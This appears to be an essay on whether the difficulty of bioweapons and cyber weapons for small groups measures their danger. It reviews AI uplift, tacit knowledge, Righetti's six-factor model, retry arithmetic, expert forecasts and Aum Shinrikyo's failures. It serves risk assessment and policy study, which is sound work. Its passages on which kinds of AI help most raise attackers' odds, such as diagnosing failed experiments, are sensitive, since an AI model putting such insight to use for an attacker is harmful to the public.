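# Whether the difficulty of biological and cyber weapons for small groups is a good measure of their danger

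## The claim and the terms it uses

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms or toxins released deliberately to injure or kill. Cyber weapons are programs used to disrupt, damage or take over computer systems and the machinery they control. States have run the largest programmes of both kinds. Since at least the 1980s, analysts have also asked whether a small group (one person or a handful of people acting without a state's support) could do harm on a comparable scale. They are asking again because AI systems can now answer technical questions and write software.

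A common claim is that small groups pose little danger because biological and cyber attacks are too hard for them to carry out. A mass-casualty biological attack or one of the most damaging kinds of cyber attack takes skilled people, equipment, money and secrecy. Analysts call these requirements barriers, since a group that lacks any of them is less likely to succeed. People who agree on how high the barriers are can still disagree on whether their height is a good measure of danger.

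### The argument from difficulty

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Weapons that do great harm require many different skills, and the work fails if any essential part of it fails.
2. Small groups lack most of these skills and cannot easily acquire them.
3. AI systems supply words, such as explanations, instructions and plans. They do not supply practised hands or a working organisation.
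4. Therefore the danger from small groups is low, even when they have AI to help them.

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI gives the plainest version of the reasoning in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. She describes a biological weapon as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance, the chance that all of them succeed is less than 1% (1 in 128). That figure assumes one try at each step, so a group with the time and money to repeat failed steps would have better odds. She says that AI helps a good deal with research and planning, that most of the remaining steps are physical, and that improving the odds on a few of them leaves the overall odds very low.

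The claim that small groups lack the skills draws on the history of weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies such programmes at George Mason University, stresses that a biological agent is not yet a weapon. She argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that each later stage of development needs its own expertise, and that joining the stages is itself difficult.

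*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the chatbots then in public use did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack above what the internet already allowed. It argued that information is only one part of the path to harm, and that no harm occurs until somebody makes and releases something physical. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale makes a similar point in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), warning that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The same article lists working out why an experiment failed among the skills that a textbook alone cannot teach, but adds that AI models have begun to help with this.

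### Knowledge, uplift and expected harm

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and others can follow, such as a published laboratory protocol or the recipe on a bag of flour. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice or by working beside others, and that is hard or impossible to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the example of a grandmother who knows exactly how much a "pinch" is. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) remark in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a good recipe book cannot turn its reader into a Michelin-starred chef.

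Writers on weapons use the term "tacit knowledge" in different ways. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, use it to mean skill from hands-on experience that people cannot easily put into words. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio use it more loosely in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, where it can cover any know-how that a laboratory experiment requires. Ouagrham-Gormley objects to definitions that reduce it to a stock of verbal tips. She includes communal knowledge, which a team holds together and no single member has in full. A restaurant crew that gets through a busy Saturday night has this kind of knowledge, and much of it is lost if the cooks leave for different restaurants.

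The definition of tacit knowledge affects the argument. If tacit knowledge consists mostly of tips that nobody has bothered to write down, an AI system might supply a fair amount of it. Text can help much less if the knowledge lies in physical skill and in teams.

Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with an AI system over a baseline, which is what the same person could do without it. The gain can be in time, as when someone finishes a tax return in an evening with a chatbot instead of a weekend with the official guidance, or in ability, as when someone finishes a return they would otherwise have given up on. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, asks about ability in biology, specifically whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks that would otherwise be beyond them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares,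 2026) also includes speed in its definition. Under either definition, a chatbot that gives excellent answers provides little uplift to someone who could have found them with a search engine, unless finding them was the hard part.

A novice is a person with little or no training in a field, so an experienced accountant is a novice at plumbing. High qualifications in a neighbouring field do not always help much. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a PhD in neuroscience describes looking up a half-remembered protein in a public database and finding the entries close to unreadable.

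Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over the possible events. Suppose a homeowner faces a 1 in 50 chance each year of a burst pipe that costs $5,000, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that costs $300,000. The pipe adds $100 a year to expected harm and the fire adds $300, so the fire makes up three quarters of the total even though it is twenty times less likely.

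### Three conclusions that the argument might support

"The danger from small groups is low" may mean that a small group is unlikely to carry out a mass-casualty attack today, or that such an attack will stay unlikely. Some readers take it to mean that the total danger from these weapons is low. People often treat these claims as one in debates, although the premises above only partly support each of them.

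The difficulty of these weapons best supports the claim that an attack is unlikely today. But difficulty bears on the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the chance of an attack also depends on how many people try. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in its modern history. These figures support the view that attacks are unlikely, but they also suggest that difficulty is only part of the reason, since many people with relevant training have evidently had no wish to attack anyone. This gap between skill and motive worries Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company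 Anthropic, who fears that there are many malicious people of average ability and that AI could give them the skill they lack.

The claim that attacks will *stay* unlikely assumes either that the barriers will hold or that defences will improve at least as fast as the barriers fall. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, calls it unclear how long today's bottlenecks in equipment and supplies will last, given progress in laboratory automation and outsourcing. Chan and colleagues judge that the barriers between a design on a computer and a physical organism are narrowing, but they report that no published study has shown AI taking a new human pathogen all the way from design to experimental confirmation. Defenders of the argument can reply that people have predicted the fall of these barriers for four decades. That record is a reason for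 caution about the next prediction, but it is weaker evidence if AI differs from earlier technologies in a relevant way. It may, because AI can answer questions about a failed experiment, which a gene-editing kit cannot do.

A low probability of attack makes the total danger low only if the harm is also limited. To use invented numbers, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people gives an expected 10,000 deaths a year, while a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that kills five gives half a death. The conclusion also requires that actors other than small groups add little to the danger, which is hard to defend because a barrier that stops every novice may not stop them. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, distinguishes the lone individual, whom restrictions on materials and information may stop, from the well-funded group or state programme, which is harder to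 stop. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but add that a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when a state already has specialists and advanced laboratories. Insiders (people with authorised access to a laboratory) bypass many of the checks that keep others out.

### How biological and cyber weapons differ

Each group that attempts a biological attack has to produce the physical agent with its own labor and equipment, whereas anyone who obtains a program can easily copy it and benefit from its author's skill, even if they could not have written it themselves. The premise that AI supplies only words is therefore much weaker for cyber attacks, where code that a model writes may run without changes. (Even within biology, Chan and colleagues find that AI helps mainly with digital tasks.) Some pathogens also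 pass from person to person, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts their capacity to replicate and travel the globe with the local effects of conventional weapons. Malicious software can spread through networks in minutes, but only to machines with a weakness it can use. A software company can sometimes repair that weakness within days, while a new vaccine takes months or longer.

Biological and cyber weapons differ less clearly in how they cause harm. The legal scholars Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt argued that code harms only indirectly, through the system it infects, while a biological agent does its damage itself. Fidler, in *Cyber Capabilities Are Not Weapons of War?*, replied that many pathogens also do much of their harm indirectly, through the body's own immune response and through health systems that cannot cope. In both cases, the damage depends on the condition of the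 target. But Fidler wrote that cyber operations had not, at that time, raised fears of threats to human life as grave as those from biological weapons.

### From the 1980s to the present dispute

Warnings that technology would soon remove the need for skill date to the 1980s, according to Ouagrham-Gormley. She finds that people have made the same prediction about DNA synthesis, then synthetic biology, then the gene-editing method CRISPR, and now AI. She calls this the "de-skilling" narrative.

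In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, gave the worry its most general form. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nuclear weapons in fact need material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom considered a matter of luck.

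His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

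Bostrom holds that the more destructive a single incident would be, the harder it can be to cause while the world still counts as vulnerable. He imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, and most cities would probably survive. He then imagines an equally hard project, with the same team and the same amount of time, that produces a biological agent able to kill billions from a single release. He concludes that civilisation would probably fall within a few years in that case.

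Difficulty protects by keeping the number of capable people small. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a billion people with the means would include about a thousand willing users, while ten thousand would most likely include none. When the harm is extreme, one success may be enough. But Bostrom stipulates that the biological task is only moderately hard. He offers no evidence that five semi-skilled people could do it, and defenders of the argument from difficulty deny that they could. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

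The economist Robin Hanson, replying in 2018 on the blog Overcoming Bias to an early version of Bostrom's paper *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage over time. He cited Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. Sandberg found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb but no strong trend in the damage that small actors do, partly because the heavier weapons need large support teams. This is a good objection to the claim that individuals have grown steadily deadlier, but a weaker one to Bostrom's argument, which concerns a discovery that would break with the earlier pattern.

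The current dispute is largely about how much protection the need for skill still provides. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacles are building up tacit knowledge and fitting the parts of a programme together, so assessments that focus on access to information and technology exaggerate the threat. Brent and McKelvey, in the version of their paper that RAND published in December 2025, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security and that AI models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

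## How difficulty enters an estimate of risk

The debate over how much protection the need for skill provides is partly about what share of people could do the technical work. The expected number of deaths per year also depends on how many people have the means to try, how many of them want to, how often someone stops them, and how much harm a successful attack does.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates each of these for one kind of attack. Righetti, who works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, wanted to turn the results of AI companies' biological tests into estimates of risk. His model covers epidemics that a "lone wolf" deliberately causes with a virus. He defines a lone wolf as one to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people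 within three years. The model leaves out state programmes and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person, so its results cover only part of the risk from biological weapons.

### A model with six factors

The model multiplies six factors to get expected deaths per year:

A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people of a given type who have the education and the money to try.
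- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
- O is the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including discovery.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Difficulty affects the estimate mainly through L and O. It also affects E, since an attacker might pick a virus that does not spread well.

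Righetti makes separate estimates for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else with enough money. He then asks what would change if AI systems passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI would raise the share of the second group who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, AI would help the same group write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The table gives his values before and after AI help, or a single figure where he leaves the value unchanged.

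| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Not stopped (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a year, per million people (R) | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

For all three groups, he puts the chance that a release leads to an epidemic at 20% and the deaths in an epidemic at 2.5 million.

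Some of his changes are assumptions that do not follow from the two tests. He doubles the PhDs' success rate because an AI that can teach beginners would probably help specialists too. He doubles the other groups' willingness to try because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. He leaves O unchanged, even though the scenario includes help with planning. He reasons that the people AI newly enables would be less capable than those who could manage without it, and that this roughly cancels out the help.

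Before AI help, an estimated 20% of the 150,000 PhDs could make the virus, or 30,000 people. An estimated 67% of those would not be stopped, which leaves about 20,000. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, there would be 0.006 attacks a year, or about one every 166 years. The same steps give 0.002 attacks a year for the bachelors and 0.0007 for the others. The total is about 0.0087 attacks a year, and a fifth of these become epidemics, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.17%. With AI help, the same calculation gives 0.069 attacks a year and a 1.4% chance of an epidemic.

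Righetti's own results are slightly lower, at 0.15% and about 1%. Eleven reviewers then made their own estimates with the same model. Six were subject experts and five were "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Their 90% ranges are in brackets below.

| | Before AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, author | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
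| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, author | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The author estimates an extra 12,000 deaths a year, which comes to roughly $100 billion at the US government's value of about $8.75 million per life. The reviewers' agreement with him is weaker support than it looks, because they had read a draft of his estimates and reasoning before giving their own. They also disagreed a good deal with each other, and on several factors one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's.

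### How far to trust the numbers

One row of the original summary table appears to carry the wrong label. It describes O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". But in the detailed discussion of that factor, Righetti gives 65%, 26% and 26% as success rates, and he explains that PhDs get the higher figure because he expects them to cope better with the obstacles. The totals also fit this reading. He reports that 89,000 people could carry out the work today. If the rates give the share not stopped, the figures in the detailed discussion multiply to about 98,000 people and the rounder figures in the summary table to 152,000. If the rates give the share stopped, the totals are about 233,000 and 278,000. (His text also mentions 50% for the less trained groups, which matches neither set.)

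The remaining gaps come partly from rounding and partly from his method. He gives each factor a range instead of a single value. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the draws, and repeats this 100,000 times. The headline figures are the medians of the results, with half of the runs higher and half lower.

The median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. Suppose that each of three boxes has a 60% chance of holding $1 and a 40% chance of holding $100. Each box has a median value of $1, but the median total is $102, because at least one box will probably hold $100. Similarly, the median chances of an attack by the three groups of attackers are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, which sum to 0.5%, but the model's estimate of the combined chance is 1%.

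The figure for deaths causes a second mismatch. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people should give 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the model's figure is 2,000. Righetti assumes a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths and a skewed distribution (a lognormal). The 2.5 million is close to the mean, which a few very large values pull well above the median of about 1 million.

Expected harm should be measured by the mean rather than the headline median, because the mean reflects the rare runs with enormous death tolls. If the model's results are roughly lognormal, their ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year before AI help and nearly 60,000 with it, each about four times the published median. The ratio between the two scenarios is nearly the same for means as for medians.

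Righetti considers the evidence good for the number of people and the severity of epidemics, where he could use education statistics and records of natural outbreaks, but poor for laboratory success, willingness to try and the chance that a release spreads. On laboratory success, some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a PhD biologist would struggle to make a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought that most beginners could do it with online resources. A panel of 12 experts consulted by Rose and colleagues in 2024 gave beginners a 0% to 5% chance and highly skilled individuals 55% to 75%. Righetti's estimate of 20% for PhDs is well below the range for highly skilled individuals because his forecasting survey pointed to only about 11%.

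Willingness to try is even harder to estimate. The estimate for PhDs ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100, while the estimate of their success in the laboratory ranges from 5% to 50%, a factor of 10. He finds that the wide ranges in his baseline results come mostly from uncertainty about the PhDs' motives and about how bad the worst epidemics could be. A perfect laboratory study would therefore settle how difficult the work is but leave most of the uncertainty about present risk.

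### Who would carry out the attacks

Before AI help, PhD biologists carry out about 70% of the attacks in the model, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people it counts. They are more able to attack and are assumed to be more willing. Righetti does not report the split with AI help, but his values imply that people with a science bachelor's degree would then carry out about 63% of attacks, PhD biologists 18% and everyone else 19%. Attacks by PhD biologists double, but their share falls because attacks by people with a science bachelor's degree rise 22-fold.

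In his results, the number of people able to carry out the work grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold because most of the newly able people belong to groups that rarely want to try. If AI left their willingness unchanged, so that R did not double, the same arithmetic would give a rise of just under fivefold instead of nearly eightfold. A good part of the estimated danger in this scenario therefore depends on a guess about how people respond when a task gets easier, and no test of an AI system measures that response.

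In the model, the failure rate of attempts is also a poor measure of the danger. If people who could not succeed tried at the same rate as people who could, there would be about 2.6 serious attempts a year, three quarters of them by people with neither kind of degree, and about 1 in 300 would end in the release of a virus. With AI help, there would be about 5.2 attempts a year, and about 1 in 76 would end in a release. Nearly 99% of attempts would still fail, so someone who judged the danger by how often attackers fail would notice little difference, even though the chance of an epidemic would be about eight times higher.

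In Righetti's estimate, the effect of raising one factor depends on the others. When he raises only the chance that people with bachelor's degrees succeed in the laboratory, from 1% to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only the share of them willing to try, to 1 per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. When he raises both, they exceed 100,000.

Harm can grow without any change in the number of capable people. In a further scenario, AI or some other tool also helps attackers identify a more dangerous virus. The number of people who could make a virus stays at 981,000, but the chance that a release becomes an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the deaths in an epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths increase from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. An assessment based only on the number of people who can do the laboratory work would miss this increase.

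### Steps, retries and discovery

The six-factor model treats the laboratory work as a single step. Olvera divides the project into seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, but the resulting 1 in 128 (0.8%) chance of completing them all assumes only one try at each step. Laboratory workers often repeat failed experiments, and an attacker could do the same until they ran out of time or money.

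Retries are easy to add to the example. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and let d be the chance that a failed try leads to discovery, which ends the project. The attacker succeeds at once with probability p. Otherwise, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), the try fails, nobody notices, and the attacker is back where they started. If s is the chance of eventually completing the step, then s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)s. Solving for s gives:

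s = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If p is 50% and d is 10%, each step has a 91% chance of eventual success, and the chance of completing all seven steps is about 51%. If d rises to 50%, those chances fall to 67% and about 6%. The table shows the chance of completing all seven steps for other values.

| Chance that one try at a step succeeds | One try only | Retries, 50% chance of discovery per failure | Retries, 10% chance | Retries, 1% chance |
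|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00001% | 0.0007% | 1.1% | 55% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 6% | 51% | 93% |
| 80% | 21% | 44% | 84% | 98% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows the right values of p and d, which would differ from step to step. But the table shows that knowing each step is hard is not enough to judge the risk, which also depends on how often failures lead to discovery. Someone who fails nine times out of ten at every step has almost no chance of succeeding if failures often lead to discovery, but a better than even chance if they almost never do. How often they do depends more on policing, suppliers and neighbours than on biology.

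The formula also assumes that the attacker can keep trying forever. If nobody is ever discovered but each step allows a fixed number of tries, then with p at 50% the chain has a 13% chance of success with two tries per step, 39% with three and 80% with five. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on persistence, and Righetti has some evidence that few attackers persist for long. He estimates that the share of attackers still at work roughly halves each time the length of the project doubles, based on past plots, studies of how terrorists prepare, and a survey of forecasters. Of those who put in at least a month, about 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. He also checked this pattern against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships.

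In the seven-step example with no discovery, an attacker needs 14 tries on average. At a month per try, that takes over a year, by which time more than nine in ten would have given up. The forecasters he draws on also expected success to depend heavily on persistence. They gave someone with a bachelor's degree in science a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. He concludes that 85% of this group's successes today would come from the few who keep going for at least six months. To raise the total by much, an AI system would therefore have to get people to succeed within three to six months, which is a demanding standard, or keep them motivated for longer. He mentions the second possibility but does not include it in his model.

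Retries help only if the attacker notices the failure. Olvera points out that checking the work between steps has its own risks, and that people who skip the checks discover a failure several steps later. In the extreme case, the attacker learns only at the end that something went wrong and has to start over. Each full run then has a 1 in 128 chance of success. If each failed run carries a 10% chance of discovery, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 7%, compared with 51% for an attacker who notices each failure as it happens. This suggests that help with diagnosing failures could matter more than help with the original plan. An AI system that can diagnose them raises the odds that the next try succeeds and may also keep the attacker from building on a failed step.

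Multiplying the chances of success at each step also assumes that the steps are independent. A person who manages the first three steps of a difficult project is probably more skilled or more determined than average, so their chance at the fourth is better than average. If half of all attackers have a 90% chance of success at each step and the other half have a 10% chance, the average is still 50%, but a randomly chosen attacker has about a 24% chance of completing seven steps at the first try. That is about thirty times the figure for independent steps, and nearly all of the successes come from the skilled half. A milder split of 70% and 30% gives about 4%.

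Correlated skill works the other way once retries are plentiful, because repeated failure is often a sign that the person cannot do the task. With the 90% and 10% groups, unlimited tries and a 10% chance of discovery per failure, the chain succeeds about 47% of the time, slightly less than the 51% for independent steps. The unskilled half can keep trying, but discovery usually comes first. (People also learn from failure, which would push the figure back up.)

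Righetti allowed for this link between skills when he set O. His comparisons with other plots suggested that about 20% of would-be attackers in general would get past the practical obstacles, and he raised the figure for people who had already shown they could do the laboratory work. One reviewer objected that a good scientist may be terrible at keeping a secret. The objection has some force because technical skill and secrecy are different talents, but it is weaker if the laboratory work mainly selects for patience and care, which help with both.

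In his instructions to reviewers, Righetti warned of a more general problem, the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who split an event into many stages tend to end up with a probability that is too low, because they forget that each stage assumes success at the earlier ones and hesitate to give any single stage a probability near 100%. The number of stages is also partly a matter of taste. Splitting each of the seven steps in two and again putting every step at 50% would lower the odds from 1 in 128 to 1 in 16,384, though the task would be the same. In one of his own rough checks, Righetti gives each of a procedure's 14 hard steps the 3% error rate found in surgery, which leaves a 65% chance of getting through all of them. He notes that even this figure is biased downwards, because a surgeon who has just done ten operations well is more likely than average to do the eleventh well.

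Olvera's argument does not depend on the exact figure of 50%, and she makes an exception for attackers with very substantial resources. She is right that help with a few steps leaves the odds of completing the chain in a single attempt very low. If AI raised three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing all seven would go from 0.8% to 4.6%. An individual attacker would still very probably fail, but the chance of success would be almost six times higher, and so would the expected harm if the same number of people tried. Her conclusion is about whether a given person would succeed, but the relative increase also matters for the total danger.

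### What experts predicted

Another approach is to ask experts for the overall risk and let them break it down themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI systems reached certain levels of ability. The median expert's baseline was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

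Most participants thought that AI would not reach this level until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. This does not necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5%, because many participants, when imagining a world in which AI had passed the test, probably pictured systems that were more capable in other ways too. The early pass could mean that the danger has arrived sooner than expected, or that the test was easier than it seemed and is a weaker guide to real attacks. The survey results don't show which is true, but they do show that experts were poor at predicting AI progress in their own field.

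When the institute asked participants to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% for passing a written test, although the ability to make a virus is far closer to an attack. Participants may have seen other barriers, or a lack of motive, as the real limit on the risk. Or they may have found it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities and given much the same answer to any alarming scenario. That second possibility is a reason not to read much into the exact figures.

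The same experts expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two safeguards were in place. AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against users who try to get around their restrictions, and major economies would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Of the six factors, these measures affect L and O, because the first makes it harder for people to get the AI's help and the second makes it more likely that somebody stops them.

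The survey's baseline of 0.3% is twice Righetti's 0.15%, but the two estimates cover different events. The survey counted every epidemic that humans might cause, including those from laboratory accidents, and set the threshold at 100,000 deaths. Righetti's model counts only deliberate attacks by very small groups, with a threshold of 10,000. He suggests that accidents may explain part of the difference. The estimates are also not independent, since he used answers from the survey for several of his factors. Their rough agreement shows that people who know the subject tend to give similar estimates, but no deliberate epidemic of this kind has occurred to check them against.

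The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about a trial by the research organisation Active Site, which tested whether access to AI helped novices with laboratory work. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results, and that their estimates moved closer together. The forecasters also predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

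A fivefold gain in ability is consistent with a twofold gain in risk, and Righetti's values give nearly the same result. If people with a bachelor's degree in science succeed in the laboratory 5% of the time instead of 1%, and everything else stays the same, the chance of an epidemic rises by a factor of 1.9. The increase is smaller than fivefold because most of the risk in his baseline comes from PhDs, whom the change does not affect. His result matches the forecasters' partly by luck, since they were considering a wider set of causes. If AI made the bachelor's graduates ten times as likely to succeed, the same calculation would triple the risk, and most of it would then come from people who could not have done the work without help.

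## What past groups achieved with biological agents

Forecasts of biological attacks rest partly on guesses about how many people would try and how many would succeed. There are very few past cases to check those guesses against. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, wrote that only one group had ever tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

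Aum failed despite having thousands of members and a great deal of money, far more than a handful of people would have to work with. How strongly this supports the argument from difficulty depends on why the cult failed, and the people who have studied it most closely disagree about that.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and apparently tens of thousands of followers in Russia. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* cites a US Senate estimate that the cult's resources exceeded $1 billion by then, while the glossary of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published the essay, gives $300 million to $1 billion. By either estimate, Aum could afford to spend millions of dollars on weapons. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out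 the crimes, and ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing the sites' purpose.

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from interviews with its leaders, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on conversations that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, began in 2008. A second edition (2012) revised some of the findings. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, never spoke to the research team, so the account of that work comes mostly from his colleagues.

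Asahara first taught that his followers could prevent an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. In February 1990, he and other senior members ran for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, but none of them won a seat, and Asahara received only 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. He then ordered his deputies to obtain botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria produce. Danzig and his co-authors calculate from one member's recollections that the cult may have made 450 tonnes of liquid, nearly all of it broth meant for growing the bacteria. Members released large volumes of it in 1990, but nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning.

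That autumn, police arrested three of the leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed biological work in 1992, this time with anthrax, and released material in 1993 without harming anyone, as far as investigators can tell. Neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack. Scientists later identified the bacteria as a harmless vaccine strain. A second attempt with botulinum toxin in 1993 also failed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts six failed biological attacks and 12 chemical attacks between 1990 and 1995.

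The cult's chemical work went better. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, led the effort to make the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 200. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway. Prosecutors first counted 11 deaths and later 13, and some recent accounts give 14. The usual figure of more than 6,000 injured mostly reflects how many people sought compensation. Danzig and colleagues believe that only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm.

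The leaders rushed the subway attack because they had learned that a police raid was days away. They had destroyed a purer stock of sarin that winter after a news report made them fear discovery. Danzig and his co-authors believe the attack would have killed more people with the purer stock.

### Why the biological work failed

Rosenau concluded that a deadly biological attack may be far harder to carry out than many people had claimed, since Aum failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. But he also suggested that cults may be especially unsuited to the task, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. If Aum failed partly because it was a cult, its failure is weaker evidence about what a more level-headed group could do. However, people who want to kill thousands of strangers may seldom form level-headed groups.

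Bleek thinks that the cult's bungling mattered as much as the inherent difficulty of the work. Its members spent days in a Serbian archive researching earthquake machines and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. They mass-produced biological material without evidence that they had a dangerous strain to begin with. Yet Bleek doesn't think that a slightly more careful Aum would have succeeded. He calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that several obstacles would each have been enough to cause it, so that clearing one would have left the cult facing the next. (He worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, so the two accounts are not fully independent.)

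Many of the cult's mistakes came from how it was organised. Endo had trained as a virologist, but Aum chose to work with bacteria. His rank, which he owed largely to his religious standing and fundraising success, kept his programme going despite repeated failures. Because the leaders confined the work to people they trusted, they could not advertise for a specialist or easily get a second opinion. They also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the Center for a New American Security's account of the study's launch there.

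Despite this, Danzig and his co-authors see the case mainly as a warning about persistence. The cult stopped its weapons work several times but always resumed it. It switched from one biological agent to another, then from biology to chemistry, and redesigned equipment that had failed. "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same," they wrote, as quoted by Fox News. They compare the danger to Russian roulette, in which the empty chambers give a false sense of safety.

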